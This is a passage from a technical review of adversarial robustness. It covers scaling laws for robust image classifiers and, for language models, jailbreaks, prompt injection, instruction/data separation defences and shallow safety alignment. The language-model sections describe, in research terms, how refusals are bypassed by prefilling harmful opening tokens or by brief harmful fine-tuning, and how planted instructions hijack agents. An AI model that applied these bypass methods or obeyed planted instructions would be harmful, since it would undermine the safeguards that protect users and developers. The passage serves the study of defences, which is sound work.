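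Model size and data quantity together account for less than a fifth of the remaining loss. Making both ten times larger would take a hundred times the compute and raise accuracy to about 78%. With unlimited size and data but the same generator, the formula gives 84%, and with perfect images it gives 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Part of the reason is that adversarial training runs ten attack steps per image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much compute.

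The formula correctly predicted the loss for two generators not used to fit it. It also implied that Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. According to the formula, size and data can largely replace each other, and halving a network from its best size requires only about 10% more compute, spent on additional images, to compensate.

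The 90% ceiling is less certain because it lies far outside the measurements. A second formula that fitted the data about as well has a loss floor of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%. The conversion is a line fitted to runs with much lower accuracy, and it reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes would have a loss above zero, because these networks train on slightly softened labels that discourage full confidence.

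### How do people do on the same images?

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the images themselves could explain the ceiling. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked images and got about 64% right on average. If we assume they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%, almost exactly the forecast ceiling.

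Some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because the attack had given the animal features of another species. Such images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, so the budget of 8/255 is too large for some tiny images. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

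The close match between 90.46% and the forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. The human score comes from only three colleagues and depends on an assumption about the images they never saw. The attack also targeted one network rather than people. Attacks on more robust networks tend to fool people more often, so attacking a stronger network would produce different images and a different human score. The network's corrected score also favours it, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among its failures. The 727 images show that a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible target, but they don't explain why the best network still fails on 1,902 images that count as valid.

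### Bigger data sets without adversarial training

Most large vision models never undergo adversarial training, so one might hope that scale alone makes them robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 such models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors, and fitted it to the number of training images:

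attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(images)

Ten times as many images lower the rate by 3.2 points. Over the whole range, it falls from about 36% to 23%.

Most of the apparent benefit of more training data seems to come from model size. Models trained on more data also tend to have more parameters (the correlation is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times more data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points in the rate, compared with 12.5 points for ten times more parameters. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an average rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on 155 times as many images came close but did no better. Since the 36 models also differ in architecture and training objective, these estimates don't isolate the effect of either data or model size.

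These figures are not comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench. The average covers random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask over the image, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. Most of these are fixed or random alterations, and none of the tests uses the model's gradient to search for the worst small change. A network with standard training can do well on them and still have 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks remain to be tested.

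### A mechanism or only a slope?

The fitted formulas describe how fast robustness improves, but their exponents don't come from any of the theories. In the Gaussian model, robust accuracy rises from 2% with one example to over 99% with seven. On CIFAR-10 it rises slowly, and halving the second term of Bartoldson and colleagues' formula takes 20 times as many images. The formula also stops making sense outside the range of the data. Below about 2.3 million images, it gives a lower loss for slightly imperfect images than for perfect ones, which no mechanism would predict.

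The law of robustness could explain why larger networks are more robust, but it doesn't seem to apply to the best networks. For 300 million distinct images of 3,072 values, it would require about 900 billion parameters, some 2,500 times as many as the best CIFAR-10 network has. Even at an effective dimension of 20, it would require 16 times as many. Yet that network is more robust than earlier ones trained on fewer images. The law applies only to networks that fit their training data below the noise level, and this one probably doesn't, because Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training images falls as the number of generated images grows. In that case the law doesn't determine how large the network must be, and the benefit of size up to 366 million parameters needs another explanation.

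The case for data is stronger, because Wang and colleagues changed the number of images and kept the rest of the training fixed. Two explanations fit their result equally well. More images may help the network estimate the robust features more precisely, as more examples improve the estimate of θ in the Gaussian model, or they may only stop it from memorising individual images and their perturbations. The first explanation predicts that the gains should continue as long as the images add new information about the classes, while the second predicts that they should end once memorising is impossible, which happens at about 500,000 images in Wang and colleagues' table. The further rise to 67.31% with longer training and more images favours the first explanation, though longer training alone could account for part of it.

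## Do the explanations hold for language models?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker can add, remove or replace tokens, but can't change one slightly, as they could a pixel. No norm separates small changes from large ones, since swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The network converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and some defences perturb these numbers as if they were pixels. But the perturbation budget, which limits the size of these changes, means little for embeddings. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets it to infinity and limits only the number of attack steps.

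Failure also means something different for language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to give a harmful response that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that someone planted in a web page or email it was only meant to read. Hu and colleagues point out that robustness to jailbreaks is therefore about output safety. The model should not produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, whereas an image classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

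### Data: which prompts does safety training cover?

A model may resist an elaborate optimised attack and then comply with a simple rewording of the same request. Hu and colleagues explain this by splitting the robust error into two parts. The first, which adversarial training addresses, comes from failing to find the worst perturbation around each training prompt. The second arises because the training prompts cover only a small part of what people might write.

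Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses together, to generate varied prompts that would plausibly lead to harmful responses. They then trained the target model adversarially to refuse 1,600 of these prompts. It became considerably more robust than models trained with earlier methods on fixed data sets. All the methods used the same number of weight updates, and the closest baseline used the same adversarial training on fixed data, so most of the gain over that baseline probably comes from the prompts.

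They also proved that the robust error on generated prompts is within 2Mτ of the true robust error. Here M is a bound on the absolute value of the loss, and τ is the total variation distance between the generator's distribution of prompts for a given response and the true one, averaged over responses (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). Nobody has the true distribution of prompts, so τ is hard to check.

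The range of attacks in training matters, as well as the range of requests. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, and adversarially trained them against attack text in one position in the prompt. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack text was moved slightly, but no model of any size was reliably robust when it was moved to the opposite end of the prompt.

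### Architecture: can a model tell instructions from data?

Language models increasingly act as agents that read emails, web pages and the output of software tools. This text enters the transformer in the same token stream as the user's instructions, and a conventional model gives a word the same embedding wherever it comes from. The model has to infer from context which words are instructions to follow. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such an architecture unless something enforces the separation of instructions from data. The proof is about guaranteed prevention and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed.

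*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from data in the embeddings. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair (a, b) with (−b, a), a rotation by 90°. The dot product of the original and rotated pairs is −ab + ab = 0, so a word's embedding as data is at right angles to its embedding in an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters.

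Six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. The comparison models had the usual architecture and used markers and a prompt to indicate which text was data.

| Indirect injection benchmark | Attack success, usual architecture | Attack success, rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
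| StruQ, familiar attack types | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attack types | 45% | 36% |

These are averages, and on the last benchmark the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. The best evidence for the mechanism is that the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often when the researchers gave only that instruction its unrotated embedding. An earlier design, which adds a learned offset to data tokens instead of rotating them, hardly helped. In both designs, the network's first layer separated instructions from data perfectly, but with the offset the separation weakened in later layers.

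The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and the models did not use tools. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The model largely lost the ability to call tools, completing 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others.

Their own design changes attention instead of the embeddings. Each attention head multiplies its weight on every token by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token comes from a trusted source, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the planted instruction, the instruction's share drops from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. Because each head learns its own gates, some heads can still attend to untrusted text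 for its content.

Shilov and colleagues compared this with SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes far more of the network's parameters using the same loss and training data. The adaptive attacker in the table is another language model that learned from its successes against a target. The last column shows accuracy on hard exam questions when the prompt includes five solved examples.

| Model | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of best adaptive attack | Exam accuracy |
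|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 0% | 97% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign | 0% | 85% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | gates | 0% | 10% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 16% | 99% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 5% | 82% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | gates | 0% | 1% | 54.8% |

The undefended GPT-OSS-20B resisted every fixed attack and almost no adaptive ones, so weak attacks flattered it, as they had many image defences.

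The figures for the gates may also be too favourable. An attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time, while one trained against SecAlign succeeded against the same gated model 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much, which is similar to what happens to PGD when a defence masks the gradient. An attacker with full access to the weights still succeeded half the time on two benchmarks, using only about three times as much compute as against the undefended model.

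The gates also have drawbacks. On one agent benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of its tasks with them and 33.7% without. GPT-OSS-20B flagged planted instructions in 3.1% of cases with the gates and 11.0% without. This seems to be because most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text. With only the gates that increased attention to that text, the model flagged planted instructions in 28.2% of cases.

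*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds labels for each token's origin into the transformer and reports that this cut the success of two white-box attacks by more than a factor of ten. The paper's explanation is that no choice of words can change a token's label. But an attacker can still look for words that influence the model despite their label, as the white-box attack on the gates did.

### Loss: how deep does safety training go?

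Safety training teaches a pretrained base model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training on the text of harmful responses. The two versions predicted very different first few tokens but similar later ones. Starting a response with a refusal is enough to make even a base model look safe. When the researchers started the base Llama-2-7B's responses with a few words of refusal, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

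The loss explains why training stops there. The probability of a harmful response is

P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole response becomes improbable even if the second factor stays at 0.99. The training examples don't lower the second factor, because people writing them do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own responses, nearly all of those responses already begin with a refusal. Li and Li's image model has a similar shortcut, because the robust feature stops growing once the brittle one has made the loss small.

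An attack that controls how the response begins therefore bypasses most of the training. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful responses without such an attack, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when its response was made to begin with five harmful tokens.

To make the training deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the refusals came at the start of the answer, and the rest came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful response. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

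| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the response already harmful | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already harmful | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text in the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for sampling the response | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The large drop in the first two rows is unsurprising, because they test nearly the same situation as the training examples. The last two rows are better evidence that shallow training is a common cause, because the new examples contained neither attack. But the optimised attack still worked half as often as before, so shallow training is not the only problem.

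*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) increased depth by training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard safety training, and they were more robust to attacks on the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that the information needed to refuse is present throughout the response. Partway through a response, the researchers inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A linear classifier could use the network's activations at those tokens to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and it did so more easily for longer responses. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens.

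Shallow training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the predictions for the first tokens changed most. They designed a loss that multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2/(1 + e^(βr))

where r is how much the log-probability of the token has risen since fine-tuning began. For tokens 2 to 5, β is 2, so a token that has become 7.4 times as likely (r = 2) gets a weight of 0.04 and almost stops learning. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1 and the weight would be 0.90. After the full attack, 4.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. For Llama, the constraint reduced what it gained from harmless fine-tuning on arithmetic problems (37.4% accuracy against 41.7%), but for Google's Gemma it did not.

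Changing the loss does not always help this much. *SecPO* (2026) replaced the standard preference loss in adversarial training against prompt injection. One white-box attack's success rate fell from 8.7% to 5.8%, but another's rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

### What does robustness cost as models grow?

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers from the Pythia family, which ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared word lengths, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports something similar for models that write text, where a larger model takes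 more resources to attack but is not correspondingly more robust.

Adversarial training worked at every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness. At any size, though, the attacker had the advantage. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse.

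Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data under a preregistered plan. Canale measured the compute that adversarial training needs, including the search for attacked examples, to bring the attack success rate on the spam task down to 10% and keep it there at the next check. Across eight models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, this compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 33 times the compute. Since pretraining compute grows in proportion to N in this family, adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03% from the smallest model to the largest.

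This doesn't contradict the attacker's advantage, because Canale held the number of attack steps fixed and compared model sizes, while the earlier comparison let the attacker's compute grow. The exponent is uncertain. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably overstated the compute that small models need and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest sizes, which shared one training recipe, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. Models trained only against random text did not reach the 10% target at any size.

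### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

A model can also use more compute when it answers, typically by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that this made models more robust to many text attacks but helped much less against image attacks. On one set of images, the attack success rate against an OpenAI reasoning model fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning effort shown.

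McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that extra compute helps a model apply its security rules only if it can still follow instructions on the attacked input, which they expect when the training data resemble the parts of that input. They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, and one with adversarial training throughout. In one experiment, they scaled compute crudely by repeating a security rule in the prompt and counted the PGD steps needed to force a wrong answer. In another, they asked the models to reason before naming the object in an attacked photograph.

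| Adversarial training | Steps with no rule | Steps with the rule repeated 5 times | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| image encoder only | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| throughout | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The step counts fit the hypothesis, although the budget in that test was 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. In one case, the attack on the most robust model worked only by making a football look like a cube, so the result was not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains from reasoning as statistically significant, but the gains of the first two models differ by just six images out of 200. In a more direct test on a single reasoning model, thousands of extra reasoning tokens made the model significantly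 more robust only after the researchers had adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own. McDonald and colleagues reply that their own gains needed little extra compute, and that lengthening the prompt instead of the reasoning avoids the problem. This reply applies to their experiment with repeated rules but not to agents, which have to reason in order to act.

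### Which image explanations have researchers tested here?

Of these explanations, the shortage of varied data applies best to language models. Hu and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the number of updates fixed, much as Wang and colleagues did with generated images. The √d rate from the Gaussian model does not apply, because it depends on a bounded change to every input value.

There is also some evidence that the choice of parameters affects which solution training finds. SecAlign and the attention gates were trained with the same data and loss, but only SecAlign learned a shortcut that made Llama answer one of the solved examples instead of the final question. This resembles Min and Vidal's finding that networks able to represent the same functions can learn different ones. None of these studies tests whether language models average features or whether large margins make them fragile.

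Other explanations are only analogies so far. Concentration of measure requires a distance between inputs. Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that work on many models from prompts that exploit one model, much as Nakkiran does for image perturbations, but they did not test whether the prompts that work on many models contain useful patterns. Superposition could make language models vulnerable too, but these studies don't test this by varying how much features overlap and measuring the effect on attacks. In models that also read images, the image explanations apply directly to the image encoder, which is why hardening the encoder helped.

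Shallow safety training, in which the loss mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, has no counterpart in image classifiers, which give one answer instead of a sequence of tokens. It is still one of the better-tested explanations, because it predicted which attacks would work, and extending the training to later tokens weakened those attacks.

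## Can the explanations tell a designer what to build?

Most of the evidence so far concerns networks that already exist. A designer has to choose the data, architecture and loss before training, when there are no weights to inspect. A theory that helps with this choice should meet three conditions:

- It predicts before training how robust a design will be, or at least which of two designs will be more robust.
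- Its predictions hold on data sets that played no part in developing it.
- The network it recommends beats a baseline that has had as much tuning.

The table shows the test applied to five of the accounts. L is the distance of the subclass centres from the mean image, and K is the number of centres.

| Account | Prediction before training | New data sets | Tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the data | a limit on every classifier | measured limits lie well above what networks reach | recommends no design |
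| Feature averaging | failure at a radius of L/√K | nobody has measured L or K for photographs | beat ReLU networks with standard training |
| Superposition | shorter attacks with more features per dimension | attacks had a similar structure on four image sets | widening the last layer added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Activation curvature | best between 4 and 10 | held on CIFAR-100 | beat ReLU by 3 points, but ReLU had nothing to tune |
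| Fitted scaling formula | robust accuracy to within about a point | fitted and tested only on CIFAR-10 | beat an earlier network by 0.9 points at equal compute |

The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues does best, and it is the only one of the five without a mechanism. The brittle-features account is missing from the table because it gives no number in advance. Researchers find a data set's brittle features by training a network and attacking it.

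### One problem, two designs

The cluster model is the best case for a design theory, because its assumptions determine what to build. With K = 100 subclasses, fifty in each class, and orthogonal centres of length 1, an ordinary ReLU network learns the class averages and fails at a perturbation radius of 0.1. No classifier can be robust beyond a radius of about 0.71. The designer can close most of this gap by changing either the activation or the labels.

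The first option is the polynomial ReLU with p = 3. The designer doesn't need to know which subclass an image belongs to or how many subclasses there are, but the subclasses have to be tight. Min and Vidal state their guarantee for data in which D/α² is far larger than K² log K, where D is the number of input dimensions and α is the typical length of the noise around a centre. For K = 100 and D = 3,072, α must be well below 0.26, about a quarter of the length of a centre. For the class-average network to be accurate on clean data, the corresponding condition grows only with K, so data can be too noisy for the robust design and still be easy to classify. The designer also has to scale all inputs to the same length, because with p = 3 doubling an input's length makes the output eight times as large.

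The second option keeps the ReLU and gives every training image one of 100 subclass labels. Whether this reaches 0.71 depends on how long training lasts. Let λ be the logit that the network gives a subclass at its own centre. If the attacker again lowers the dot product with the input's own centre by a and raises m opposing ones by b, the summed softmax probabilities of the two classes tie when

e^(λ(1−a)) − 1 = m · (e^(λb) − 1)

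The shortest perturbation that satisfies this is 0.14 when λ is close to zero, 0.33 at λ = 2, 0.57 at λ = 5 and 0.71 at λ = 10. It grows with λ because softmax suppresses the wrong subclasses only once the logits are large. The theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees robustness only once the logits have grown to the order of log K, which takes on the order of K⁸ times as many training steps as the averaging result. The proof also requires on the order of K⁷ training examples, or 10¹⁴ here, so it gives little guidance about practical sample sizes.

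Partial knowledge of the subclasses also helps. If the designer can only sort the images into groups of g subclasses each, and the neurons average within each group, an attacker can spread every change over g centres. This shortens the perturbation by a factor of √g, so the network fails at a radius of 1/√(2g).

| Labels | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclasses per label | 50 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
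| Failure radius | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The two designs therefore require different knowledge. The activation relies on an assumption about the shape of the data that is hard to check for photographs. Somebody has to look at the images to create the labels, but people can often name subclasses without knowing anything about their geometry. If the assumption about clusters is wrong, the theory can no longer be used to choose between the designs. Both have improved robustness on real images under standard training, but a designer would need to know whether either adds anything to adversarial training.

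### Why do the best components depend on one another?

Stevinson and colleagues point out that attacks find whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which gives a simple reason for components to interact. Suppose the network in the example also has leftover weights in directions the data never use, and that these alone would let an attacker succeed at a radius of 0.2. Removing them changes almost nothing, because the attacker can still exploit the averaging at 0.1. Changing only the activation raises the radius to about 0.2, while making both changes raises it to 0.71. A designer who tests one change at a time would therefore reject the first and undervalue the second.

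The clearest practical example of such an interaction is between architecture and data. For years, wide residual networks led the robustness rankings on the CIFAR data sets, while vision transformers did poorly. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and 50 million diffusion-generated images from Wang and colleagues. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

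| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer (ViT-B/2) | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer (ViT-L/2) | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer (ViT-L/2) | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last figure is higher than the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which is larger and was trained on better synthetic images. The 0.6-point margin between the first two rows is less certain, because Wu and colleagues compared the transformer's settings by test-set accuracy, and changing one of them, the weight of the robustness term in the TRADES loss, moved robust accuracy by up to 0.6 points.

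Without generated images, the smaller transformer had only 77.2% clean accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a convolutional network in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When generated images made up nine tenths of each batch, the transformer's clean accuracy rose to 94.4%, and its robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. Transformers therefore clearly overtook convolutional networks in clean accuracy once generated images were added. It is harder to establish whether they also did so in robust accuracy, because the two groups used different attacks on the networks trained without generated images.

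The optimiser's effect also depends on the architecture. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual stochastic gradient descent with Lion, whose steps depend only on the sign of a running average of gradients. The change barely affected a wide residual network's robust accuracy (67.42% against 67.31%), but the transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, compared with 94.4% with Lion. A designer who reused the settings that suit residual networks would have concluded that transformers are unsuitable.

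These results also test the scaling formula on a new architecture. For the larger transformer after 10,000 epochs, the formula predicts 73.1% against PGD, or about 72% under AutoAttack, which is three points too low. It is also about three points too low for the smaller transformer, but only about one point too low for Wang and colleagues' residual network. The formula therefore describes one family of networks, and a designer could not have used it to discover that another was better.

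### Crossing forty backbones with two losses

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varied several choices together. It adapted 40 pretrained image networks, covering 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters, to each of six small data sets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. It used two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and three ways of adapting the network: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, updating all the weights for 5 epochs, or training only a new last layer for 50 epochs. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations.

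Training used only ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack with three norms, and common corruptions, so they measured how well robustness carried over to perturbations the network had not trained on.

With 50 epochs of full updates, larger networks did better than smaller ones, and TRADES did better than ordinary adversarial training. The best combination was a convolutional network of 80 to 90 million parameters, pretrained with labels on 22,000 ImageNet classes and adapted with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all data sets and tests. A convolutional network came first on all six data sets.

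Several of these rankings changed with the other choices:

- TRADES gained more over ordinary adversarial training as networks grew. It helped convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention, but made no difference on average for pure attention networks.
- Among the smallest networks, hybrids did better than convolutional networks.
- Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places when adaptation was limited to 5 epochs or to the last layer. With 50 epochs of full updates, the best of them came ninth.

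The convolutional networks' success does not necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues' result, because the conditions differ. Transformers did better when trained from scratch on 50 million images, while convolutional networks did better when pretrained networks were adapted to small data sets. The mechanisms in the earlier sections predict neither ranking, since they do not distinguish attention from convolution.

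The study also offers a way to predict the results of full training with less compute. Training only the last layer ranked the combinations more like full training did than 5 epochs of full updates did. However, this method favours robustly pretrained networks that others overtake under full training, so it is least reliable for choosing a type of pretraining.

The paper advises adapting a robustly pretrained network with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because five of the six best results with such networks came from a switch. This advice doesn't follow from the experiment. All five robustly pretrained networks had used ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was better in general. Even if the two losses were equally good, five or more of the six best results would come from a switch 11% of the time. Some architectures among the 40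 networks also come with only one kind of pretraining, so the comparison of pretraining methods partly compares architectures.

### Where the recommendations conflict

The explanations conflict most sharply over weight decay. It shrinks the leftover weights in the subspace model of Melamed and colleagues, but in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers it squeezed the representation into fewer dimensions and increased interference. Between decay strengths of 0.6 and 0.7, the number of dimensions fell only from 10 to 9, while the correlation between the attacks and the class overlaps jumped from 0.40 to 0.68. Ten class directions can be orthogonal in ten dimensions but not in nine, so a jump there fits the superposition account, if the estimated dimension is that precise. Research on compressed networks is also divided. Barsbey and colleagues list studies that found compression helpful and others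 in which the effect depended on the type and degree of compression and on the attack.

Wu and colleagues trained their best transformer with a weight decay of 0.5 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0001 to zero. Over some 490,000 steps, these settings would shrink whatever remained of the starting weights by a factor of about 200,000, assuming that the decay applied to every layer. Leftover starting weights therefore cannot explain why this network still fails on a quarter of the test images under attack. The example also shows that strong weight decay is compatible with high robust accuracy under adversarial training, but it does not show what decay does under standard training.

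To settle this, researchers could train one transformer in the standard way at several strengths of weight decay and measure the smallest perturbation that fools each version. They could then repeat the measurement with attacks confined to the directions in which images vary, and again with attacks confined to the remaining directions. As decay increases, the smallest successful unrestricted perturbation should grow if leftover weights matter more and shrink if interference matters more. Training a second set of networks with decay only in the first layer would remove the leftover weights there without directly compressing the last layer, where Stevinson and colleagues measured the overlap.

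Batch normalisation eases training but can amplify perturbations. At test time it only rescales and shifts features, so we can fold it into the preceding convolution without changing any output. A network without normalisation can therefore compute the same function, so the harm must come from the function that training finds. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, limiting the Lipschitz constants of the convolutions alone may achieve little, because the normalisation layers can restore the amplification.

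An experiment could limit the combined Lipschitz constant of each convolution and its normalisation layer. Researchers would train networks with and without normalisation under the same limit, stop them at the same clean accuracy and measure their robustness with AutoAttack. If normalisation reduces robustness by amplifying perturbations, the two kinds of network should be equally robust. If it does so by steering the network towards brittle features, the normalised networks should still be less robust.

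A layer of fixed width can reduce superposition only by storing fewer features, as Elimadi's toy model did after adversarial training. Adding dimensions avoids this loss. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, widening the bottleneck from 20 to 100 dimensions raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.3% to 70.2%. But Huang, Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks became more robust when their last stage had less capacity.

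To resolve this, researchers would have to vary width and overlap separately. At each of several widths of the last stage, they could adversarially train one network as usual and another with a penalty on the cosines between class directions. If overlap is what matters, robust accuracy should follow the measured overlap whatever the width. If narrow networks do better because they memorise less, robust accuracy should follow the number of weights, and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images should shrink as that number falls. The experiment would cover only the last layer, because it is the only layer whose feature directions are known without a sparse autoencoder.

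### What can an automated search teach?

A designer can also let a program try many architectures instead of relying on a theory. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to look for convolutional networks that resist attacks without adversarial training. Each run started from NSGA-Net, a network that an earlier search had produced. In each of 100 generations, the program made four altered copies of the current best network, trained each in the standard way for 10 to 30 minutes and kept the best. Mutations could add, copy or remove layers, change the connections between them, or alter settings such as the activation and the optimiser.

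Once the population's average fitness, at first just clean accuracy, reached 80%, the program ranked networks by

17·C·A / (C + 16·A)

where C is the clean accuracy and A the share of correctly classified images that survive the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. The score gives much more weight to C. The winner had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, and a network with 95% and 22.5% would have scored the same. Valentim and colleagues also had to exclude networks that gave the same answer for more than 90% of images. Such a network is correct on one class, and attacks rarely change its answer, so A is misleadingly high.

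The researchers then trained the winner and NSGA-Net for longer, first in the standard way and then adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. The percentages under attack cover only images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Standard | one-step attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.7% | 47.9% |
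| Standard | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial | two AutoAttack components, ℓ2 0.5 | 60.8% | 71.0% |

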